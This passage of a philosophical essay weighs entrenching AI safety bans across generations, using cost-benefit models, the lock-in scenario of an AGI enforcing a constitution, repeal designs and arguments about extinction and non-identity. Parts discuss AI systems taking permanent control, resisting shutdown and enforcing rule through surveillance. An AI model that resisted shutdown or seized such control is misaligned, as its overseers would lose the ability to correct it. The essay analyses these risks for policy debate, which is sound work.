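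A related difficulty comes from Karnein, whom Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey cite. Promoting future people's autonomy normally means respecting whatever preferences they turn out to have, rather than replacing those preferences with our own judgment. An entrenched ban replaces their preferences with our judgment on one subject, so its defenders need to show that the subject is exceptional.

### What a mistaken rule costs

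Defenders of entrenchment usually appeal to the asymmetry between a needless ban, which people can later repeal, and a catastrophe, which nobody can undo. This is a good argument for passing a ban as an ordinary statute but a weaker one for entrenching it, because the argument relies on repeal and entrenchment makes repeal harder. If repeal takes two votes with an election in between, a mistaken ban may stand for an extra four years or so. If it takes an amendment to the US Constitution, the ban may stand for decades after most people have seen the mistake. If nobody can lawfully amend the ban, the asymmetry disappears, because a mistaken ban is also irreversible unless the constitution is replaced.

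A simple inequality shows where the balance lies. Entrenching a rule, rather than passing it as an ordinary statute, pays if:

**extra catastrophe risk averted × loss from the catastrophe > chance that the rule is mistaken × its yearly cost × extra years it stands**

The numbers in this example are invented, and one unit is the harm a needless ban does in a year. Suppose entrenchment cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 0.001, and the catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm. The expected benefit is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 units. Suppose also that there is an even chance the ban is mistaken, and that entrenchment would keep a mistaken ban in place for an extra 15 years. The expected harm is 0.5 × 1 × 15 = 7.5 units, so entrenchment does more good than harm. If repeal is so difficult that a mistaken ban stands for an extra 30 years, the expected harm rises to 15 units and exceeds the benefit. The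 two are equal at 20 extra years.

The relevant risk is much smaller than the total risk from AI. Entrenchment helps only if a majority would otherwise repeal a necessary ban, the repeal would lead to catastrophe, and the higher threshold would prevent the repeal. Suppose the chance of such a majority is 10 per cent, 2 per cent of such repeals would end in catastrophe, and the higher threshold would prevent half of those repeals. Multiplying these gives the 0.001 in the example. Someone who thinks a foreign company would build the system anyway should use a lower figure.

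Making repeal harder prevents more reckless repeals but also prolongs mistaken rules, and these two effects probably don't grow at the same rate. Raising the threshold from a bare majority to two-thirds would stop most of the reckless repeals that any threshold could stop. Banning repeal altogether would stop only the few that could still win two-thirds support, and it would let a mistaken rule last indefinitely.

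A defender might answer that 10,000 is far too low, since the loss could run to billions of units if it includes everything that future generations would have enjoyed. Even an unamendable ban then seems to pass, but a mistaken ban that never ends also harms all those generations. If a catastrophe would destroy the whole value of every future year, and a mistaken ban would destroy a small fraction of it, the length of the future appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. With the same two probabilities, permanent entrenchment is worthwhile only if that fraction is below 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2 per cent. A ban on a narrow class of uncontrollable systems might do that little harm, but one that prevented a cure for cancer would almost certainly do more.

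Paine would have rejected the whole calculation, since he thought that no generation has the right to bind another, whatever the benefits. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must let a bare majority in 2040 take a risk that could leave the people of 2090 with no power to decide anything. That outcome would conflict with Paine's own view that every age must be as free to act as the ages before it.

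### Rules that AI could enforce for ever

In Jefferson's day, the hold of past lawmakers over the living weakened with time. Lawmakers die, enforcers lose interest, and eventually somebody finds a way round even the most rigid clause. Advanced AI might change that. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever human minds can, would make it possible to preserve a set of values or an institution for an extremely long time.

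In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill, who co-wrote the proposal for a second chamber, describes how this might work. Suppose one government or alliance dominates the world and wants to fix a constitution permanently. It builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution, and puts it in charge of the AI systems and robots that serve as army and police. These systems watch for anybody who tries to build machines loyal to something else. The government stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack can destroy it. As the enforcing systems learn and change, the government can reload the original AGI to check that their goals have not changed. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

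A single country could do the same within its own borders. Two countries could bind each other by treaty if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to know what they were loyal to. He thinks some treaties of this kind, though not necessarily permanent ones, would appeal to both sides because they would avoid the losses of war.

These possibilities undermine the old arguments about consent. Jefferson derived his 19 years from a table of deaths, and MacAskill similarly treats death as a natural limit on how long any set of values lasts. Machines that maintain and copy themselves don't die, and the rulers who own them might not either, if AI led to treatments for ageing. Rulers could also choose the preferences of the beings that come after them, most of whom MacAskill expects to be AI systems. If they did, nobody would oppose the constitution, and both Paine and Madison would have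 to count that silence as consent.

AI safety rules run this risk because of what they prohibit. Enforcing a worldwide ban on superintelligence requires detecting secret attempts to build it, and AI may be by far the best tool for that. A system that can find and stop every unauthorised AI project would also give a regime most of what it needs to stay in power permanently. If the system enforced a mistaken ban that no living person could change, the safety rule would itself be irreversible. If a few officials controlled the system, they could use it to rule permanently, which is one of the catastrophes the ban was meant to prevent.

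A successful ban without exceptions may prevent permanent enforcement by an AGI, since nobody would have one. But governments often exempt themselves from rules about dangerous technology, and systems below the legal threshold may still be very good at surveillance. Permanent enforcement also requires people to know how to give an AGI a goal that it keeps. If they don't, it won't work as planned, although an AGI with an unintended goal and control of the police would be a different kind of catastrophe.

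The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that even a power that dominated the Earth would meet competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue". Such a power could still bind everyone who lives before then. His other observation is more troubling for supporters of entrenchment. To stop one culture's values from taking over too soon, MacAskill would create enough central power to halt change for a while, and whoever holds that power might be reluctant to give it up.

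MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes how a temporary arrangement could become permanent through "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one. For example, leaders who are secure for ten years might use that time to develop the means to stay secure for the next fifty. A legal end date is therefore not enough if the people or machines that enforce the rule can also control the vote on whether it ends.

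### Expiry dates and renewal votes

The obvious answer to the dead-hand objection is to entrench a rule for a limited time. Forethought's *Better Futures* includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways of keeping humanity's options open. A grim American example shows that an expiry date can work. The Constitution of 1787 prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out amending that clause until then. Congress passed a ban in 1807, which took effect on the first day the Constitution allowed. The clause protected a great evil for twenty years, and might have done so for much longer without the expiry date.

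One way for an AI ban to expire is to lapse after, say, 15 years unless a majority renews it. Jefferson wanted laws to work this way, and it gives every generation of voters a real decision, but it sacrifices a good deal of safety. Madison noticed that the obstacles that make old laws hard to repeal would make expiring laws just as hard to renew. A minority that could never win a repeal vote might still block renewal, or a government might collapse when renewal was due. He feared that such a gap would produce anarchy in property rights, which a later law could at least sort out. A later law would be useless if the ban on superintelligence lapsed for six weeks and a company released a system that nobody could control.

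In the other version, only the entrenchment lapses. After 15 years the ban becomes an ordinary statute, which stays in force until a majority repeals it. Missing the renewal vote therefore doesn't end the ban, but a reckless majority could then repeal it. Renewing the entrenchment should take as large a majority as adopting it did.

On the earlier numbers, this second version might be worth the weaker protection. If it cut the extra time a mistaken ban stays in force from 30 years to 15, the expected loss would fall from 15 to 7.5. Even if it gave up a fifth of the protection, the benefit of entrenchment would be 8, slightly more than the loss.

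### Repeal that depends on evidence

A fixed date does not depend on whether the danger has passed. Tying repeal to evidence, on the model of the German climate ruling, would avoid this problem. For instance, an ordinary majority might be allowed to lift the ban only after two independent testing bodies had reported that engineers could reliably shut such systems down, even when the systems had a reason to resist. This fits Waldron's point better than a vote threshold does, because it makes repeal easier once there is evidence that the systems can be shut down, while keeping it hard for a majority that is merely tempted to lift the ban.

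If evidence of safety can lift a ban, the protection it gives depends on the tests and the people who run them. A system might behave well in a laboratory and badly outside it, and companies that stand to gain from repeal may pay for much of the research. Strict evidence rules could also make the ban permanent in practice, because if nobody may build a banned system even to study it, nobody can produce the evidence needed for repeal. To avoid this, the ban would have to permit some tightly supervised experiments, which carry part of the risk it exists to prevent.

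### Thresholds that fall over time

Repeal could also become easier in stages. A ban that began in 2030 might require two-thirds of the legislature to lift it until 2040, three-fifths until 2050 and a bare majority after that, when many of the people who had adopted it would be dead. This follows Jefferson's logic closely, since the original voters' power over the rule declines roughly as they die.

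Jefferson proposed a similar rule for new laws in *Jefferson to Madison*, a letter of 20 December 1787. Every bill would have to wait a year and then pass unchanged by a bare majority, unless two-thirds of both houses agreed to pass it sooner. Applied to repeal, this rule would let a bare majority lift an AI ban after a year and a two-thirds majority lift it at once. The faster route would be a mistake for AI bans, because a large majority in a panic can do as much irreversible damage as a small one.

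Because everyone knows in advance when the threshold for repeal will fall, a company that wants to build a banned system can prepare while the threshold is high and campaign for repeal when it drops. Repeal could also become easiest just when it is most dangerous, since more companies will be able to build a dangerous system in 2050 than in 2030 if computing power keeps getting cheaper. Legislators could let a fresh two-thirds vote restore the original threshold for another ten years, so the stronger protection could last as long as two-thirds of the living still wanted it.

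## The argument that present people's interests are enough

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill today's voters too. According to the present-interest argument, their interest in staying alive is enough to justify strict safety rules, so supporters of those rules don't need to claim to speak for the unborn. The argument avoids the problem of mandates and requires only the widely shared belief that governments should protect their citizens from being killed.

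Shulman and Thornley give the fullest statement of this argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They claim that standard cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use for road safety and pollution, supports far more spending on preventing catastrophes even if it gives no weight to future generations. They also argue that democratic governments should not go further on behalf of future people than their citizens accept.

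### What a small cut in risk is worth

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,300 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $13 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price at which they would sell their own lives. Officials estimate it from surveys or from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. The US Department of Transportation used a figure of $11.8 million in 2021 and has since raised it to more than $13 million.

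The basic calculation for a catastrophe that kills everyone is short. If a policy cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, its value to Americans is:

**340 million people × $13 million × 0.001 = about $4.4 trillion**

That is about $13,000 per person, or roughly a seventh of a year's national output.

Shulman and Thornley reach a lower figure because they choose cautious inputs. They count any catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, so they put an American's chance of dying in such an event at five in nine. With a population of 330 million, reducing the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points then saves about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the department's 2021 range, which gives $1.27 trillion. They then assume the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion. Their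 proposed programme covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, and would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

With 340 million people and $13 million per life, the same cautious method gives benefits of about $1.25 trillion, though the programme's costs will have risen too. On Shulman and Thornley's preferred assumptions, which include a cut of 0.5 points, the benefits were already more than 20 times the cost.

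The method is known to work less well for large risks, because someone who would pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death may not have $130,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 chance. The size of the risk reduction is also a guess. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours, and judge that their programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. But the AI part of the programme, research on safety and governance, would cost at most $10 billion. On their original cautious figures, its benefits would match its cost if it reduced the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

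### Where citizens' willingness to pay runs out

Many longtermists think it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley object that a government acting on this belief would have to accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and regulate technology so cautiously that people alive today miss out on cures, and voters wouldn't keep such a government in office.

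Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley would have governments consider future people's interests only through citizens' "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount they would give up for the sake of others. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things that mainly benefit later generations. Shulman and Thornley recommend that longtermists try to persuade people to pay more, but also commit to asking governments for no more than citizens will support. Otherwise, the public may fear that longtermists would sacrifice living people if they could, and exclude them from politics.

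They think this restraint sacrifices little safety, because the first measures achieve most of the reduction in risk. They imagine a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10 per cent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. A measure that halves either chance removes half a percentage point. A second measure that halves the other chance removes only a quarter of a point, because the first has already halved the total risk.

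Shulman and Thornley's position is hard to combine with entrenching AI rules for the sake of future people. They call a policy democratically unacceptable if a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it, and entrenchment is a way to maintain a policy after the majority has stopped accepting it. The living could still entrench a rule for their own protection. Shulman and Thornley point out that many people would benefit from a safer world but few have an interest in working for one, so a majority might let a useful rule lapse through inattention. That gives living people a reason to bind themselves, but the reason no longer applies once they have died.

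Letting willingness to pay decide the matter is also morally objectionable. It would make the interests of someone born in 2090 count in policy only as far as they overlap with those of strangers alive today, or as far as those strangers would pay to protect them. We don't usually decide what people owe to those they endanger by asking how much they would like to pay. If a town poisons a river, its duty to the people downstream doesn't depend on how much its residents would pay for clean water there.

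### Jones's estimates of what to spend on AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied similar reasoning to AI alone. He observes that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) during the Covid-19 pandemic, when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

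In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and safety. Spending on safety lowers the chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a period, usually ten years. She should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good in safety as it would in consumption. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies:

**s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life**

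Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones values a life at $10 million, about 180 times an American's yearly consumption of $56,000. If the other two terms are set deliberately low, at 0.01 each, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so she should spend about 1.8 per cent of her income.

His main estimate is much higher. He assumes that the risk is 1 per cent without any spending, that half of it can't be removed at any price, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which for the United States is more than $4 trillion a year. The risk would fall only from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

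Other assumptions give very different answers. If only a fifth of the risk can be removed, the figure is 5.9 per cent of GDP, and if the initial risk is 2 per cent, it is 23.2 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and in about 65 per cent of runs it was at least 1 per cent. But in 33.1 per cent of runs it was nothing, because the risk was too small or money did too little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how well money reduces this risk, so the average reflects the ranges he chose more than facts about AI. Jones admits in an article by Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

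These figures exclude the welfare of future generations. When Jones adds a future population the size of the present one, with each life worth twice as much as the remaining life of an average American today, the main estimate rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. The remaining risk falls from 0.67 to 0.56 per cent. So a selfish public would achieve three-quarters of the risk reduction that a moderately generous one would, which fits Shulman and Thornley's claim that concern for the living is enough to achieve most of it.

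Jones's model assumes that somebody will build the technology and that the only choice is how much to spend on making it safer. Shulman and Thornley's programme also funds research, and they don't estimate the losses from a ban. The main loss would be the benefits people forgo, which could be worth far more than any research budget.

### Weak evidence about the probabilities

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe. The largest survey Jones cites, published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2024, asked more than 2,500 AI researchers. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, and the averages were above 10 per cent. In 2020 Toby Ord estimated the risk from AI at 10 per cent over a century. He multiplied a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by a 20 per cent chance that it would then lead to existential catastrophe. In 2021 the philosopher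 Joe Carlsmith put the risk by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

These figures are informed opinions, and they agree less than they seem to, because some cover only extinction, others include permanent disempowerment, and they refer to different periods. No comparable event has happened, so nobody can check them against a historical rate. People who are good at building AI may not be good at forecasting it. Shulman and Thornley report that researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers to slightly different versions of the same question. The estimates also predate the systems of 2026, which might justify higher or lower figures.

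For policy, how much a given rule would reduce the risk matters more than how large the risk is, and the surveys don't include estimates of that reduction. A cheap rule that halves a 1 per cent risk is well justified, but a ban that companies abroad would ignore is not, even if the risk is 10 per cent.

### When the living should take the gamble

If AI could cure most diseases, people alive today would have a lot to gain or lose from it. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked what risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year. The answer depends on how much they value becoming richer. In slides summarising the results, Jones (2025) reports that they should accept a 33 per cent risk if each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being. The acceptable risk falls to 2 per cent or less if extra consumption loses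 its value faster than that, which he considers at least as plausible for people who already consume a lot.

This result changes if AI also improves medicine enough to halve death rates. Even people who care little for extra consumption should then accept a risk of about 25 per cent, because each of them cares about the total chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes this reasoning further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that if superintelligence goes well, everyone could permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once then increases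 life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance of extinction. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that we should accept a 97 per cent risk, because waiting might make the launch safer. Each year of waiting allows more safety research, but some people die before they can benefit. In his simplest model with timing, the living should launch when the risk has fallen to:

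**(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)**

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate now, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk.

The table applies this formula to people with different life expectancies, assuming that the risk starts at 20 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. The last row uses a different calculation, which maximises humanity's chance of survival instead of anyone's lifespan. It assumes that other dangers carry the invented 0.1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe used earlier, and that a successful launch would remove those dangers.

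| Whose interest | Risk at which to launch | Wait from a 20 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with 10 years left | 48% | None |
| Someone with 40 years left | 19% | 8 months |
| Someone with 70 years left | 11% | 5 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.9% | 29 years |

On Bostrom's assumptions, about half the people now alive would be dead after 29 years, having given up their chance of a very long life to protect people who come later. A government should wait for decades if those later people count, but only for months if they don't. This is the clearest case in which representing future generations would change the decision, though it depends on whether we owe anything to people who would never exist if the gamble failed. Bostrom sets their interests aside in this paper, but in work published in 2003 he showed that very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made its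 survival more likely.

Living people's interests also differ. A ten-year-old may have 70 years left, so she has reason to want more caution than the average voter, but she can't vote. Old and sick people have reason to want advanced AI launched sooner. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would probably shorten the best delay further.

### How far the gamble depends on its assumptions

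The very short waits depend mainly on the assumption that AI would nearly abolish death from ageing. If success gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the person with 40 years left should wait nearly 11 years instead of eight months. Giving less weight to later years also lengthens the wait, but by less. With the 3 per cent discount rate that Bostrom uses as his middle case, the wait rises from eight months to about two and a half years.

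Life expectancy is also a poor guide to what people want. Bostrom grants that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, and he adjusts later models for this caution. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58 and so has much to gain from longer life, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He may think the risk is higher or slower to fall, but many people also care about what happens after their own deaths.

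In Bostrom's example, a grandmother may prefer delay for her grandchildren's sake, while they may prefer speed for hers, and he expects such concerns to roughly cancel out. That may be true among the living, but people not yet born can't prefer speed for the sake of people alive now. Concern for them can therefore only favour more caution, unless the benefits of launching early would also last for them.

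Even on Bostrom's assumptions, the living have reason to want some safety rules. In his more detailed models, the best policy is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, so that researchers can test the actual system. Heavy spending on safety is also consistent with this, so Jones's two papers don't contradict each other. Present interests support a permanent ban least, because everyone now alive would die without the treatments. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause might become permanent, though he says his models don't imply any particular policy. A ban that lapses when tests show the systems are safe would suit the living much better than one that only a two-thirds vote can lift, whatever the evidence.

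### Harms that the living would escape

Future people's interests also matter when the damage comes after everyone alive today is dead. Suppose we could prevent an AI catastrophe that would do $4.4 trillion of harm in 2126. At the 7 per cent discount rate in Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation, preventing it is worth only about $5 billion today, and almost none of the benefit would go to present voters. A government might therefore let AI systems gradually take over courts, armies and ministries, even if it expected that in a century people would no longer be able to take them back. Voters who cared only about their own lifetimes would have little reason to object.

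Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save hardly any of the people alive today but might save humanity's future. They would probably help more after a pandemic than against a hostile AI system, which could search for the survivors. A better AI example might be protecting the skills and institutions that people would need to govern themselves again if they had come to rely on machines.

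Loss of control might also leave the living comfortable. Bostrom observes that a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. So on his assumptions, the living might accept a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction, perhaps as high as 100 per cent. A system that took permanent control but cured diseases and kept everyone fed could greatly increase their life expectancy. A calculation based on statistical lives would then show a large benefit and no deaths.

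Many people would still hate to live under such a system, and cost-benefit analysis could include what they would pay to avoid it. But others might trade their vote for several more centuries of healthy life. Their descendants would inherit the system without having agreed to the trade, and could not reverse it. According to the trusteeship argument, this makes the trade wrong even if every living person gains from it.

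## Who is protected if the catastrophe is extinction

The argument that future people need protection because they can't vote seems to apply to nobody if the catastrophe is extinction, which is the case where the stakes are highest. Future people living under a government of machines could complain about it, but after extinction there are no future people. Suppose a legislature lifts its AI ban in 2060, over the objections of a commissioner for future generations, and an AI system kills everyone in 2065. The commissioner had claimed to speak for the people of 2100, but the repeal didn't deny them a voice, because they never exist.

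The puzzle remains even if the ban stays in force and humanity survives. The people of 2100 will then exist and may be glad of the ban. But a repeal that led to extinction would not have wronged them, because they would never have existed to suffer from it.

### Missing people and different people

In its usual form, the non-existence problem is that people who don't exist yet can't have rights now, so it may seem that we can't violate their rights. Iñigo González-Ricoy, writing on the Blog of the APA, finds this version easy to answer, because future people will have rights once they are born and those rights already limit what we may do. Someone who buries a bomb with a hundred-year timer wrongs the woman it injures, even though she wasn't alive when he buried it. Extinction makes the problem harder, because this answer doesn't cover people who are never born.

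The non-identity problem is about people who do exist but would not have existed under a different policy. Derek Parfit's analysis of it has been central to the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*. An AI ban would change which firms hire, where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. A couple who conceive a month later have a different child. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have been born under the other policy. Suppose repealing the ban leads to permanent control by AI, and a woman born under it in 2120 has a life worth living. She can't say the repeal made her worse off, because without it she would not exist.

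A single repeal can raise both problems. Suppose it carries a 5 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction follows, there are no later people, and if it doesn't, the people of the distant future are people who would not have existed without the repeal. Either way, the repeal makes none of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If only that kind of harm counted, their interests would give us no reason to avoid the repeal, even if the chance of extinction were 50 per cent. Most people will conclude that other considerations must count too.

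The affected-interests principle also has trouble here. A decision normally affects someone's interests by making them go better or worse than they otherwise would, but there is no "otherwise" for a person who would not have existed. The political theorist Clare Heyward pressed this difficulty in 2008. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey cite her on the broader, causal sense of "affected", which most theorists prefer to the legal one.

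A defender could reply that nothing affects a person more than bringing her into existence. But the principle then includes too many people. If a housing subsidy leads couples to have children earlier, it affects both the children they have and the different children they would otherwise have had later. No government could represent everyone who might be born under every option, and most of these possible people could exist only if others did not.

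Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, accepts that our decisions affect even who later people will be. He concludes that we can't avoid a kind of paternalism towards them and should practise it reflectively, taking into account their future right to govern themselves. This is sensible advice, but it describes a duty of the living, and one could accept it without believing that later people are entitled to a say today.

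### Who is left after each catastrophe

If a legislature repeals the ban and extinction follows, the people it most clearly wrongs are those the AI system kills, many of whom may have been unborn when the ban was adopted. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, nearly 4 billion people will be born between 2030 and 2060. If a ban that voters entrenched in 2030 prevents a fatal repeal in 2060, it saves most of those people from being killed. They were future people in 2030, but by 2060 they exist and a repeal can't change who they are, so neither the nonexistence problem nor the non-identity problem prevents them from having a complaint.

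This preserves part of the case for protecting future generations, but it weakens the case for appointing someone to speak for them, because by 2060 the adults among them can vote against repeal themselves. The representation argument does not cover people who would have been born after the extinction. The trusteeship argument can cover them only if our duty to keep self-government going is owed to something other than the beneficiaries.

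If humans survive but permanently lose control to AI, the people who live afterwards lack something important. Those alive when control was lost can compare their lives before and after. The non-identity problem applies to their distant descendants, but those descendants exist, and it makes sense to ask whether earlier people treated them justly. The trusteeship argument works well here, because the duty to hand on self-government doesn't depend on who receives it. The representation argument also applies if the replies to the non-identity problem succeed, although its weaknesses concerning mandates remain.

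Permanent rule by a few people has the clearest victims. The rulers in 2120 could let their subjects vote but choose not to, and they can't use the non-identity problem as an excuse because those subjects already exist. After a loss of control to AI, there may be no such wrongdoer, because it is doubtful that a machine can wrong anybody. Blame would then fall on legislators who might have died a century earlier.

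Rose mentions Germany in 1933, when people made decisions that did great harm to many of those born soon afterwards. Many people born later would never have existed had the Weimar Republic survived, but hardly anybody would accept that as an excuse for the politicians who gave Hitler his powers. The example is also a warning about entrenchment. The Reichstag passed the Enabling Act of March 1933 with the two-thirds majority the constitution required, after the Nazis had arrested or intimidated many of their opponents.

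### Rights for whoever comes

One reply to the non-identity problem distinguishes tokens, who are particular people, from types, which are classes of people such as "whoever lives in Germany in 2120". González-Ricoy describes this as a possible solution, in which the type has the rights. On this view, a builder who uses dangerous wiring in a school violates the rights of its pupils, whoever they turn out to be, even if different families would have moved to the area had the school been safe. FitzPatrick (2007), in *Climate Change and the Rights of Future Generations*, similarly holds that the rights of future people can bind us despite the non-identity problem.

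This reply works reasonably well for loss of control and permanent rule by a few. If whoever lives in 2120 has a right to take part in government, a policy that makes this impossible violates that right. But if humanity is extinct by then, nobody will be living in 2120 to have the right, so the policy can't violate it.

Another reply changes what counts as harm. On the ordinary view, an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. On a threshold view, an act can also harm her by leaving her below some decent minimum, whatever the alternative was. If the woman born in 2120 falls below that minimum, the repeal has harmed her, even though her life is worth living and she would not have existed without the repeal.

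It is hard to decide what the minimum for a decent life includes. A population under permanent AI control might be healthy, rich and entertained, and score high on any scale of welfare. Under the threshold view, that outcome is wrong only if a decent life requires some share in governing, which is close to what the trusteeship argument already assumes. The threshold view also implies that extinction harms no future people, because no one would be alive to fall below the minimum.

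Finding a wronged person in that case requires arguing that possible people have a claim to exist. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, defend the possibility of such an "existential" claim against the philosophers Johann Frick and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who deny that preventing people with good lives from being born makes extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that nothing in their opponents' moral theories rules out existential claims, but this doesn't establish that anyone has one.

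If possible people had claims to exist, every couple who decided against another child would be denying one. One could reply that the parents' freedom outweighs that claim, and that no comparable freedom justifies ending humanity. But this gives enormous political weight to the claims of people who may never exist, and many voters will think that only actual people can have claims. That makes it an insecure basis for a rule that most of those voters might later want to repeal.

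### Whether humanity's survival has value in itself

Extinction could be terrible without wronging the people it prevents from existing. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young, but others will outlive them. Mogensen sets out several explanations of why that matters. Some philosophers point to the vast number of flourishing lives that the future could contain. Others think we should conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity.

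Frick contrasts these two explanations in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). The first is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives, if other things are equal. The second is that humanity has "final value", meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response is to sustain it. Under the second explanation, a future with 200 billion happy lives is not necessarily better than one with 100 billion, since humanity survives in both. This avoids the result that the interests of the living hardly count compared with those of a huge future population.

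The conservation view also fits the common intuition that creating a happy person is morally neutral. The economist and philosopher John Broome objects that this neutrality is "greedy", because it can cancel out real losses. Suppose a policy deprives living people of a medicine but also leads to a million extra births. If the births are neutral, the lost medicine should make the policy worse overall. Broome argues that neutrality can't mean exactly zero value, since an extra person could be more or less happy, and the happier life would be better. Neutrality must therefore be vaguer, and the policy may then be neither better nor worse overall, despite the lost medicine. The same problem could distort a decision about an AI ban that deprives living patients of a cure.

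Value of this kind can justify an entrenched rule even if there are no missing victims. The German constitution, for example, protects animals, which have no votes and, on many views, no rights. But a rule that protects humanity's value needs some account of what humanity is. Finneron-Burns notes in *'Humanity'* that Frick asks what humanity's survival would consist in but gives no positive answer. AI makes this a practical question. If digital minds inherited our languages and sciences after the last human died, some people would say that humanity had survived in another form, and others that it had gone extinct. An entrenched ban on causing "extinction" would leave judges to decide between these views.

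Handfield argues that the impartial reasons for prolonging the species, which don't depend on anyone's particular attachments, are likely to eventually become reasons to hasten its end. He thinks the strongest reasons for survival are partial and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. If he is right, the impartial case for survival is a poor basis for a rule that nobody may ever change. It may still support a rule for this century, since his argument is about how the species should eventually end.

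People also disagree about whether extinction involves any loss beyond the harm of dying out. Torres (2025) distinguishes three positions in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. On equivalence views, extinction is bad or wrong only because of how it comes about. On further-loss views, it is also bad because everything that would have come later is lost. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humanity ceased to exist, though someone who believes this can still condemn an AI system that kills people against their will. A ban on building such a system can therefore win support from people who hold any of these views, without a clause declaring that the future is valuable.

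### What the living would lose

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. By "afterlife" he means the lives of others after one's own death. He thinks most of us would be dismayed, even though we wouldn't experience the disaster or die any sooner because of it. He doubts that most of us would first weigh the end of joy against the end of torture to see whether the result was good on balance.

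He also expects many of our activities to lose their point, and his main example is cancer research. A cure may take many decades, so the asteroid makes finding one less likely. Even an immediate cure would help patients for only a short time. The same reasoning applies to building institutions, reforming society and protecting the environment.

Some of the dismay comes from the thought that people we love will die violently. A second example, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, removes that element. Humanity becomes infertile, so no one is born, but nobody dies early. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, James's characters fall into apathy and lose interest even in immediate pleasures such as food, sex and art. Scheffler conjectures that people in such a world would stop valuing much of what they value now.

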